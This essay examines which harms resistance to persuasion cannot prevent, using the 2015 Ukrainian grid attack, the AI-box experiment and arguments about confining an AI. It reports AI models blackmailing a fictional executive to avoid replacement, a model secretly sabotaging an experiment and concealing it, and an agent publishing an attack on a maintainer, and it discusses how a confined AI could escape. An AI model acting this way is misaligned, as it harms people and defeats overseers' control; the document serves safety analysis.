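The inference would hold only if nothing mattered except judgement and character. Feinberg mentions that Socrates and the Stoics held something close to this, treating damage to a person's character as the only real harm. A Stoic gatekeeper could consistently say that losing her savings, or even her life, would not harm her. But she couldn't accept those losses on behalf of her colleagues or the people outside the building, most of whom are not Stoics. Her own judgement wouldn't be fully secure either, because a blow to the head or months of broken sleep can ruin it without anyone persuading her of anything.

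## Harm that does not pass through a person's beliefs

The blow to the head is easy to classify, but many harms are harder because they happen in several steps and the victim's beliefs matter at only some of them. One way to classify these harms is to go through the steps in order, hold the victim's beliefs fixed at each step as they were before the adversary acted, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. If it would, resistance to persuasion could not have prevented it, with an exception for moods and habits that is discussed below.

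Resistance to persuasion may not help even when a harm depends on a changed belief, because the belief may be true. For example, a woman gives her purse to a man with a knife because she believes he has a knife, but doubting it would not make her safer.

It also matters whose beliefs we hold fixed. Suppose a fraudster persuades a bank clerk to release Boris's savings. Boris would still lose the money if his own beliefs were held fixed, but not if the clerk's were. Resistance to persuasion would therefore have prevented this theft only if the clerk had it.

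### Acting directly, or through other people

On 23 December 2015, operators at three Ukrainian electricity companies watched intruders move the cursors on their screens. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the intruders had stolen passwords from staff, and that the network required only a username and password. They changed the passwords to lock the operators out, and shut down one substation after another. They opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* reports that more than 230,000 residents lost power, some for as long as six hours.

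The operators understood that they had lost control of the grid, but knowing this did not help them. A stricter login check would have helped more than any amount of firmness. Their position fits the philosopher J. R. Lucas's definition of force as "what happens irrespective of how recalcitrant a man is", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry. An adversary can use this kind of force on someone's bank account, heating or body as well as on her equipment.

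An earlier step in the same attack did depend on beliefs. That summer, the attackers had emailed employees of the companies a document and asked them to "enable content" to read it. Those who clicked installed the attackers' software. If everyone had seen through the emails, the attackers would have needed another way in. By December, though, the control room staff could not have prevented the blackout by being more skeptical.

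An adversary can also try to influence the people around a victim rather than the victim himself. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used charting library matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act on its own with broad permissions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh, according to Willison (2026), a blogger who recorded the episode at the time.

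Shambaugh did not change his mind, and the code stayed out. But in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. That figure is his impression from a limited sample, so the true proportion could be quite different. Because his reputation depends on what other people think, the damage to it would have been the same however firmly he held his own view. Only resistance to persuasion among the post's readers could have reduced it.

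The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations it attributed to Shambaugh, and later admitted that an AI had fabricated them. He knew they were false, but the article's readers did not.

It isn't clear how much of this the agent did by itself. Its owner later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment, according to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on the Longterm Wiki. Shambaugh had already acknowledged that a person might have told the agent to write the attack. How independently the agent acted affects what the episode shows about AI agents, but the post would have harmed Shambaugh in the same way if a person had ordered it.

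The third party does not need to believe anything false. A clerk who takes a bribe to empty Boris's account understands the arrangement. Training clerks to spot deception would not stop him, but requiring a second clerk to approve large transfers might.

### Coercion

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published an analysis of coercion that has shaped most later philosophical work on the subject. Applied to the owner who signs to save her son's job, and slightly simplified, it lists six conditions:

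1. The developer aims to keep her from refusing the sale.
2. He communicates a claim to her.
3. He claims that if she refuses, he will bring about a consequence, her son's dismissal, that makes refusing less desirable to her than not refusing.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not refuse.
6. Part of her reason is to make the dismissal less likely.

Only the fourth condition requires her to believe what the developer tells her, and even then she only has to believe that he means his threat, not that selling is wise. A threat therefore does work through a belief, but that belief is often true, and a good judge of evidence will recognise a real threat more reliably than a poor one. If she dismisses everything the developer says, she does well when he is bluffing, but when he isn't, her son loses his job, although she keeps the house.

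Social pressure can also produce compliance without agreement. John Stuart Mill wrote that intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them".

Someone known never to give in to threats may receive fewer of them, because a threat that cannot work is usually not worth making. This protects the owner only if the developer believes she will not give in and has no separate reason to punish her, such as frightening the next homeowner. Such firmness is different from resistance to persuasion, since a gullible person can be stubborn under threat and a sceptical one may give in at once because she has judged the danger correctly.

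Nozick's analysis leaves out direct force, and it counts a threat as coercion only if the victim gives in. Whether a threat works may depend only on the victim's mood that day, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so some philosophers prefer to define coercion by what the coercer does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that the agent attacked Shambaugh to coerce him into reversing his decision. Shambaugh did not reverse it, so on Nozick's account the agent at most attempted coercion.

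In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether AI models would turn to blackmail. Its paper *Agentic misalignment* describes a simulated company in which a model could read all the email and send messages without approval. The model had instructions to promote American interests, but the emails it read showed that the company was taking a more global direction. They also showed that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that shared the new aims, and that Kyle was having an affair.

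Researchers ran this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to its prompt raised its rate to 12%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, they saw no blackmail.

The emails implied that Kyle's colleagues had already tried to change his mind and failed. The researchers included this so that the model would expect honest argument to fail too. Kyle's resistance to persuasion was part of what made blackmail the obvious next move. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 considered emailing Kyle to suggest a discussion, judged that this was unlikely to succeed, and sent a veiled threat.

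The simulation was artificial, and Anthropic deliberately left the model no harmless way to achieve its goals. Kyle was also fictional, so the simulation measured how often models make threats, not how often people yield to them.

Later models did much better. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in 2026, reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on this test. But Anthropic also found that training a model on situations very like the test can lower its rate of blackmail there without improving its behaviour elsewhere. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. We also can't infer from the improvement how an adversary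 trained to make threats would behave.

### Removing options and the need for consent

An adversary can also get the choice he wants by removing the options a person would prefer to it. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute woman on an island work that pays barely enough to live on. She would do better on the mainland, but the employer prevents anyone from building boats. She accepts the offer, though she reasons well and believes nothing false.

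Philosophers disagree about whether an offer like this coerces her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute may be largely about words, since whatever keeps her on the island seems to be what coerces her. She could reject every argument the employer makes and still have no boat, so a hidden boat would protect her more than a course in critical thinking.

The attackers in Ukraine limited people's options too. Sobczak and Behr report that a flood of calls, which investigators later traced to Russia, tied up one company's phone lines while its staff were trying to understand the blackout. The attackers also cut off backup power to a control centre and disabled devices the companies needed to restore supply remotely. A separate emergency line would have kept phone contact available.

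People can lose options without knowing they had them. If the developer pays a rival buyer to stay away, the owner may sell to the developer at a low price because she correctly believes that she has no other offer.

An adversary has reason to use these methods only while it still needs something from the victim. The developer threatens or corners the owner because he needs her signature. If a new law let him take the house without it, her refusal would no longer protect her.

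*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something similar could happen to most people at once. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and firms need their work. Wages have made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and avoid antagonising them too much.

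If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that rely on oil revenue and depend less on their people. Elections could continue, and people might grow richer while losing influence over what the economy produced. No AI would have to plot against anyone, so there might be no adversary in the usual sense.

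A worker who understood all this would still lose her influence, as would a colleague who had noticed nothing, so keeping her beliefs unchanged would not prevent the loss. But parts of the argument do involve changes to people's beliefs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-generated culture to change what people value, perhaps by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, and they worry that influence over culture could make it harder for people to organise.

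Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the protest and political conflict that usually accompany major new technologies. People act on their interpretation of events, so even a false belief can have large effects. For example, customers who wrongly think their bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

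This objection matters for the test because a whole population's beliefs may make a difference even when one person's do not. If enough people became alarmed early enough, they might demand laws that kept human work necessary. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this and argue that firms which gain from automation will use their wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. They also point out that workers lose bargaining power once employers have an alternative to them, so opposition would have to come while people's cooperation still mattered. Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on an argument about incentives, and Jedlička on historical analogies that he calls mainly heuristic, so neither can establish how long people would have to act. On either account, a single person would lose her influence even if she saw clearly what was happening.

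### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer reads a pressure gauge that an adversary has altered. The gauge shows a safe pressure, so she opens a valve and the pipe bursts. This is a form of deception, and the harm passes through a belief, because she would have left the valve shut if she had not believed the reading. But nobody argued with her, and she reasoned correctly from what she saw, so practice at spotting bad arguments would not have helped. She needed a second gauge, out of the adversary's reach, to check the first.

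Lynch and colleagues found a similar case in a simulated AI laboratory. A model that objected to an experiment secretly altered it so that it would have no effect, and the run still produced records that made it look successful. The project leader found out by asking direct questions, including whether the model's summary had left out any changes. This worked only because the model then answered truthfully. An independent check of the files would not have depended on its honesty. The researchers were looking for failures of this kind, so the example does not show how common they are.

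Habits and moods are a problem for the test. Suppose the AI in the locked room keeps sending its longest answers in the last ten minutes of the gatekeeper's shift, and she gradually stops reading to the end. If asked, she would still say that she ought to read everything. None of her beliefs has changed, so by the test, resistance to persuasion could not have helped her.

That is wrong, because resistance to persuasion includes resistance to manipulation, which often works on attention or feelings. The developer's late call about the owner's husband could have shamed her into selling without giving her any new belief. The university experiment with mindfulness training suggests that people can get better at noticing when someone is hurrying or shaming them. The test therefore has to hold fixed the person's beliefs and any moods or habits that the adversary produced through communication.

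An adversary can change someone's mood without communicating with them. It might exhaust the gatekeeper by setting off a fire alarm near her bedroom every night, and being hard to persuade would not protect her from losing sleep. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish manipulation from nudging, which changes how someone's choices are arranged, for example by making "approve" the default button. The laboratory can guard against several of these harms at once by limiting how much she has to approve in a shift and having a rested colleague check some of it.

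The gatekeeper might also do something normally harmless that happens to help the adversary. Suppose the AI asks her what time it is, and she tells it. An accomplice program elsewhere in the building may be waiting for a signal at a set hour, which the AI can now send on time. There is nothing wrong with her judgement, and she would have answered even if the AI had not changed any of her beliefs. If the laboratory classed this as a failure to resist persuasion, it would retrain her, but a rule about what anyone may tell the AI would help more. That rule would have to account for how small pieces of information might be combined.

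The Ukrainian employees were also doing ordinary office work when they opened the document, but they clicked because they believed something false about the file. A more suspicious person might have stopped. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, models coached people to disclose confidential information. This case differs too, because someone who discloses a secret can recognise that she is doing so and has a chance to refuse.

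People often learn of a harm only once it is over. Boris was asleep while the clerk emptied his account and learned of the theft the next morning, so his belief about it played no part in causing it. Knowing earlier would have helped him, but resistance to persuasion can only help him reject false information, not supply what is missing. He needed an alert from the bank, or a delay during which he could cancel the transfer. If the clerk had told him by telephone that his balance was unchanged, and then taken more money the following night, the second theft would have depended on a false belief, and Boris could have prevented it by doubting the clerk.

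### Whether every large harm needs human help

Someone could accept all this and still think that resistance to persuasion protects us from the largest harms, because a program would need people to build a weapon or move an army, and people who can't be persuaded won't help it. Kulveit and colleagues give this view some support when they observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders.

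But an adversary that needs human help may not need it from the gatekeeper. Suppose a thousand people, including her, could each give the adversary the access it needs, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. Making the gatekeeper incorruptible would lower this figure by less than 0.01 percentage points. Her refusal would stop the adversary only if it had no way around her. Real people's chances are not independent, since colleagues share employers, habits and suppliers, but the adversary can also choose whom to approach first.

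Even a thousand people who were all immune to persuasion would not be enough for security against a capable adversary, because people can cooperate without being convinced. A clerk may take a bribe because he wants the money, and an owner may comply because she is afraid for her son. A courier who delivers a parcel of chemicals is doing ordinary work and may have no opinion about what is in it.

The objection is partly right, because large projects are harder to carry out when many of the people involved have to understand what they are doing. Any of them might refuse or warn somebody. This protection weakens when one person, or an attacker with one stolen password, can do what used to take many people. If opening each breaker had required a worker on the spot, the attackers in Ukraine would have needed accomplices at more than fifty substations.

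## What the AI-box experiment tested and what it left out

The AI-box experiment, which Yudkowsky first ran in 2002, lets someone who says that nothing could persuade her to release an AI test that claim, at least against a human. One person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper, and they exchange typed messages in private for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to let the AI out.

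### The claim and the rules

The experiment came out of a recurring argument. Someone would suggest keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with one line of communication to its programmers. Yudkowsky would answer that an AI far more capable than humans could talk its way out, and the other person would say something like "There is no chance I could be persuaded to let the AI out." So he offered to play the AI, with the other person as gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand to believe whatever they liked, and would get ten dollars for not letting the AI out.

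The first two games had no agreed rules apart from secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol, and he says he had already followed its restrictions on the AI player in those games. He was defending the claim that such an AI "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", and escaping by other means wouldn't support that claim.

The protocol therefore excludes tricks, and the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper decides to free the AI. If the AI player gets the gatekeeper to type "You are out" in answer to an unrelated question, the game continues. It also continues if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine, or grants a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

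The rules also ban real-world inducements. The AI player can promise the fictional gatekeeper anything, but can't offer the person playing the gatekeeper $100 or hire thugs to threaten them. Yudkowsky calls these "creative solutions" but says "it's not what's being tested". The rules assume that only the gatekeeper has the power and the right to release the AI. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a real AI might escape lax security by "persuading a night janitor with a cellphone", but the game excludes this unless the players agree otherwise beforehand.

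Within those limits, the AI player may lie, manipulate and make threats inside the story. The gatekeeper may answer with logic, nonsense or flat refusal, and may drop out of character, but must keep talking until time is up. One reader objected in 2002 that the AI player could lie about agreeing to the protocol itself. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and must be the one to announce that the AI got out.

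### The games

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for ten dollars, and David McFadzean did so that July for twenty. Both let Yudkowsky out. After people offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he disliked who he became once he started to lose.

*I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, by Tuxedage, gives a fuller account of how an AI player prepares. Tuxedage, a member of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, had lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. That September he played against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. He studied SoundLogic's personality and opinions, then wrote a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail. He expected to have time for seven or eight at most and planned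 to deliver them too quickly for SoundLogic to consider carefully. He had also tightened the rules so that a gatekeeper could no longer type "k" after every message or browse other websites. SoundLogic gave in and lost 40 dollars.

The other win in the title came when Tuxedage played the gatekeeper and talked the AI player into staying in the box. Later that month he lost two games as the AI. Each gatekeeper paid 300 dollars to play and would have owed another 750 for losing. He then won once more, and by his own count had two wins and three losses as the AI.

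Other players have reported single games. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes one in which the gatekeeper let the AI out. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), Datawitch describes losing to a housemate called Ra after about four hours, with no money at stake. An undated post, *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, describes an AI player's loss to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, consulting imaginary colleagues and citing imaginary laws until the time ran out.

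These reports cover fourteen games, and the AI got out in seven. That probably overstates how often AI players win, because gatekeepers who win as they expected have little reason to write about it. One commenter on Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper and never written it up. In 2013 Tuxedage himself called wins for the AI "the exception rather than the norm". The count may also be missing some AI wins. One commenter vaguely remembered a series in which every gatekeeper but one released the AI, but thought the person who reported it might have made it up.

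### Disputes over the evidence

The most common complaint is about secrecy. The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. When somebody asked for the first transcripts in July 2002, Yudkowsky refused because he thought readers would decide that those particular arguments wouldn't have worked on them. His concern was reasonable, since a commenter on pinkgothic's report wrote that, if worried about an unfriendly AI, they would never have done what that gatekeeper did. But another AI player might have tried something else on that commenter.

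Secrecy also makes cheating hard to detect. A commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or might have agreed to report a loss so that people would take the danger more seriously. Bribery doesn't fit Yudkowsky's record well, because someone buying his wins probably wouldn't have gone on to lose two games with much more money at stake. A false report is harder to rule out, because even without a prior agreement, a gatekeeper could give in partly for publicity.

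Outsiders can check a result without the conversation being published. Tuxedage let the gatekeeper from his first game read the logs of the SoundLogic game and confirm that both players had followed the rules. Hal Finney suggested in 2002 that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how committed the gatekeeper was. Expecting publication may also change what players say. Datawitch told Ra things that were too private to post, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy.

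Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated confinement and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. Those were the right opponents for testing that claim, but we can't use his results to estimate how often an ordinary laboratory employee would give in. Tuxedage chose several of his opponents by how much they offered to pay. Because the players weren't a random sample and there were so few games, nobody can estimate a success rate from them, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

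Critics also say that people are less careful guards in a game than they would be with a dangerous machine. Every gatekeeper knew that typing the words would release nothing. The results give this some support, since Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes but only one of the three with large ones. The gatekeeper who lost that one has said that he was indifferent to the money and wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. Five games are too few to separate the effect of money from differences between the players.

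Datawitch replies that the game is also easier for the gatekeeper than the real task. A real gatekeeper might have to hold out through eight-hour shifts for years, and the opponent would be more capable than a housemate. On this view, AI players' wins under these handicaps are at least weak evidence that a much more capable AI could win. I think that's fair, though it leaves open how much the low stakes helped the AI players.

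Some of the rules also favour the AI. A real gatekeeper who heard a disturbing argument could go home, sleep on it and ask other people about it, as a commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* intended to do. In the game, if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper can't consult real friends or make the AI persuade a committee. The AI player also decides what any test of the AI shows, so if the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has supplied one that works. Yudkowsky listed versions with several gatekeepers as ideas for other people to try. One gatekeeper's loss under these rules doesn't show that a laboratory that required several people's consent would have failed.

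### What a loss shows and what a win shows

A single counterexample refutes the claim "Nobody could talk me into it". Datawitch thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability, then lost to Ra. If the account of the game is honest, that belief was false. Datawitch might still have guarded a real AI more carefully, and other people may be harder to persuade.

The loss does undermine a common reason people feel confident, that they can't think of any argument that would persuade them. Alexei, a LessWrong member and one of the gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage, started out reasoning this way. According to his testimony in Tuxedage's report, he came to see it as "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded".

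The AI also only has to persuade the gatekeeper for long enough to be released, because a later change of mind would come too late. When readers asked SoundLogic whether he still stood by letting the AI out, he said that after a fair bit of thought he didn't, although the conviction had lasted quite a while.

A gatekeeper's win is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one player, using the arguments he had prepared, did not succeed in the time available. SoundLogic had won every earlier game he played as gatekeeper, but then lost to Tuxedage. Tuxedage suspects that he would have beaten Alexei with more time, but Alexei had to leave as soon as the agreed time was up.

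Tuxedage may be wrong about that, because he judged his own chances poorly. He gave himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the next gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous. Alexei put Tuxedage's chance at 2%, the anonymous gatekeeper put it at under 1%, and both gatekeepers won. But both said afterwards that they had been overconfident and had come close to giving in. Each had paid $300 for the experience, and Tuxedage wonders whether they were partly justifying the expense to themselves.

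Even a long run of wins by a gatekeeper would set only a loose upper limit on her chance of losing. Suppose she has the same chance p of giving in each time she plays, and the games are independent. The probability of ten straight wins is (1 − p)^10, which is still 5% when p is about 26%. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, ten straight wins couldn't exclude a one in four chance that she would lose the next game. That limit would apply only to opponents like those she had faced, and we could infer little from it about a more persuasive AI.

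Any number of wins would provide no evidence about the other channels, because the protocol rules them out or doesn't count them. Yudkowsky stated these exclusions and distinguished the experiment from ordinary role-play, where both sides want a fair chance of winning. In 2002 he suspected that role-players would want to let the AI escape by planting a Trojan horse, a gift with a hidden danger inside. In one of the possible variants he listed, an independent judge reads the conversation and decides whether the gatekeeper has accepted such a gift.

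The bureaucratic gatekeeper's win shows how much the standard scoring can leave out. By the end of the game described in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI had obtained the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones. The gatekeeper had also let it release microscopic robots it had designed into the atmosphere, after the story's engineers had checked them. The AI player knew that this would amount to an escape in real life, but the AI lost under the protocol because the gatekeeper had never agreed to let it out.

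Commenters on that game disagreed about how well this would work for a real AI. One thought a real AI was much more likely to use trickery than persuasion, and hoped researchers weren't putting too much effort into defending against persuasion just because it was the more interesting problem. Another, who worked in cryptography, doubted that an AI could get whatever it liked past its operators, since engineers have good tools for analysing programs and blueprints. The game couldn't settle this, because the engineers who approved the robots were imaginary.

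## Does a firm gatekeeper show that the system is safe?

Suppose the laboratory runs its own version of the AI-box game, with skilled people playing the AI, and the gatekeeper never gives in. Her director concludes that the real AI, in its locked room, can do no harm. His argument has four premises:

1. The gatekeeper has refused in every test.
2. So she would also refuse the real AI.
3. The AI can get out only if she agrees.
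4. The AI can do harm only by getting out.

Therefore, the system is safe.

The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4, and premise 1 is the director's evidence for premise 2. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false or doubtful.

### From the tests to the real AI

The director can read the records to check the claim that the gatekeeper refused in every test. He should check that nobody left out a game she lost or repeated a game until she won it. He should also look at the scoring, since the usual AI-box rules count a gatekeeper as refusing even if she accepts dangerous gifts. The laboratory could fix these problems by announcing its tests beforehand and having an outsider score them.

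The gatekeeper's record of refusals also has to be long. For 95% confidence that her chance of giving in is below 1% per game, she would have to refuse in 299 independent games in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. At two hours a game, that is about fifteen weeks of full-time work.

The inference that she would also resist the real AI is harder to defend, because her opponents were people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports, from four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, that AI can already out-persuade well-prepared experts, including world-championship debaters. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A gatekeeper who has refused only people may therefore never have faced a persuader as capable as the AI she is supposed to resist.

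In the same experiments, though, the AI's advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly, and coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. If the director limits the laboratory's AI in the same way, the tests will resemble the real conversation more closely. The participants were also discussing an issue or a donation, whereas the gatekeeper has resolved beforehand to refuse one particular request. The experiments don't measure how much that resolution helps.

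Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, offer another defence, based on their report for the research organisation RAND. They treat people as "side channels" that let an attacker bypass security protocols, but they hypothesise that persuasion is not certain to work and that an AI relying on it risks detection. The laboratory can shut the AI down before it tries again, but only if the gatekeeper recognises the attempt and reports it. The director can still reasonably hold that she would probably refuse, as long as the rest of his argument doesn't assume that she certainly would.

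### Whether the AI needs her permission

In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky qualifies his claim that a superintelligence would persuade someone to release it: "if, indeed, it doesn't do something even more creative than that". The AI-box experiment left that possibility out.

An AI could get out without any creativity if someone else decided to release it. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) lists several reasons for doing this. A company may want an AI to run its business because its competitors' AIs run theirs. Some people may think confinement is wrong, or may come to see the AI as something like their child. Researchers may believe, correctly or not, that it shares human values. Someone who is dying or losing a war may prefer a small chance of rescue to near-certain death. A director with one of these reasons can overrule the gatekeeper.

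Sotala adds that even if one group confines its AI, another group could still release a different one. That matters for the world's safety, but it isn't an objection to the director's claim about his own machine.

Thorough checks by engineers don't guarantee that the machine is secure, since even a mathematical proof has limits. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Murray and co-authors proved that information could flow through seL4's storage channels only as its security policy allowed. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a side channel in the processor that violated the proven property. The gatekeeper's record is much weaker evidence than a proof, and it doesn't cover the processor.

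The director's best reply is that he can make the premise true, or nearly true, by isolating the machine better. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that physics, information theory and the difficulty of computation would limit even a superintelligence, and that defenders might use those limits. They hope to make attacks require a lot of resources and to give people time to notice them, though they don't expect perfect containment.

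Some of the strongest critics of confinement accept that isolation is possible in principle. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and keeping everyone away would work, but the AI would then be useless. The director's laboratory can't isolate its AI that completely because it built the AI to answer questions.

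### Harm from inside the room

The same page describes a hypothetical AI that may talk only to Alice, who wants it to invent new technology. To build what it designs, she has to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the world through her without ever asking her to release it, even if she could never be persuaded to.

A confined system can also cause harm without any hostile aim. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example based on realistic medical assumptions. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It trains a model to predict who will live another six months, and treats only the patients with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for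 patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited from it, and without it they die sooner than before.

The model never left the hospital's computer or tried to influence a doctor, and checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model distinguishes between them at least as well as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under fairly simple conditions, and their simulations produced it without extreme treatment effects.

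People can also hand over decisions to an AI gradually. Sotala suggests that once an AI has a reputation for good advice, its users may lack the time or confidence to check that advice, and may follow it partly to avoid blame. The AI then makes the decisions in practice, although nobody has released it.

The director could defend premise 4 by restricting what the AI can gain from its answers, or what it can say. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design for each. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would eventually free it.

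Their counterfactual Oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic checker later scores it against what actually happened. The rest of the time, the laboratory shuts the Oracle down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the Oracle's answer and S is its score for accuracy. I equals 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. With a suitable scoring rule, the Oracle does best by reporting the value of F it would expect if nobody read its answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it has already finished without a reward by the time they read anything.

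The design depends on a checker that the Oracle can't manipulate, and it works only for questions the checker can eventually settle. The Oracle's answers may also be wrong once people act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple version to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, in a simulation where published predictions affected those profits. Its error fell to zero only for predictions that nobody saw.

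A low-bandwidth Oracle chooses from a short list of answers that the laboratory believes are safe, such as "yes" and "no". It should maximize only its reward for the current question, or it might spread a harmful message over several answers. Even if five-bit messages are safe, two separate Oracles might together produce a dangerous ten-bit message.

Both designs work well against an AI that tries to manipulate its way out. They would not prevent the harm in the radiotherapy example, because that model has no goals and could do the same damage even if it could answer only "long survival" or "short survival".

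Some questions also have more than one accurate answer. Suppose a bank will collapse if the AI publicly predicts its collapse, and survive if the AI publicly predicts its survival. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that a rule for choosing between such self-fulfilling answers gives the AI discretion, which a capable system could use to favour outcomes it likes. The paper proposes reporting a set of values instead, and one version of this treats all the self-fulfilling values even-handedly. That removes the AI's choice, though people still have to decide what to do with the set.

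The director might broaden "getting out" to include every effect of the AI's answers, but the phrase must mean the same thing in premises 3 and 4. The broad meaning makes premise 4 much more plausible but premise 3 false, because a chemist can use an answer without the gatekeeper's agreement. If "getting out" means only that someone connects the machine, premise 3 is more likely to be true, but the radiotherapy case refutes premise 4.

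### What a passed test is worth

The gatekeeper's record could still be good evidence even if it proves nothing. Bayes' rule tells us how much a test result should change our confidence:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a secure system passes, divided by the probability that an insecure one does.

Suppose the director is initially 50% confident that his system is secure, which is odds of 1 to 1. Assume, generously, that the conversation test catches every gatekeeper whom the AI could persuade. All secure systems would pass. If 80% of insecure systems would fail only by other routes, such as a software bug or a bribed technician, those systems would pass too. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, so passing raises the odds to 1.25 to 1 and the director's confidence to about 56%.

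Repeating the test wouldn't raise his confidence any further, because the 80% of insecure systems with firm gatekeepers would pass every time. If the test caught only half of the persuadable gatekeepers, 90% of insecure systems would pass, and a pass would raise his confidence to only about 53%. A single failure, however, would show that his system was insecure, because under these assumptions no secure system ever fails.

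He could fairly object that the example treats a weak gatekeeper and weak software as unrelated, when careless laboratories may have both. If half of the systems with other weaknesses also had a persuadable gatekeeper, only 40% of insecure systems would pass a perfect test, and his confidence would rise to about 71%. Her firmness would then be some evidence about the security of the whole laboratory. But a firm gatekeeper could also make other weaknesses more likely, if the laboratory neglected its locks because it trusted her.

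### Adding up the channels

The director may care more about how likely a breach is than about whether the system counts as secure. Suppose the AI has five channels, with these chances of a serious breach over a year. The numbers are invented, and conversation accounts for by far the largest share of the risk.

| Channel | Chance of a breach | Total risk if the laboratory closes only this channel |
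|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the gatekeeper | 0.30 | 27% |
| Software | 0.10 | 43% |
| Other staff | 0.10 | 43% |
| Hardware | 0.05 | 46% |
| Use of the AI's answers | 0.05 | 46% |

If the five are independent, the system avoids a breach only by avoiding all of them. The total risk is therefore

1 − 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.49

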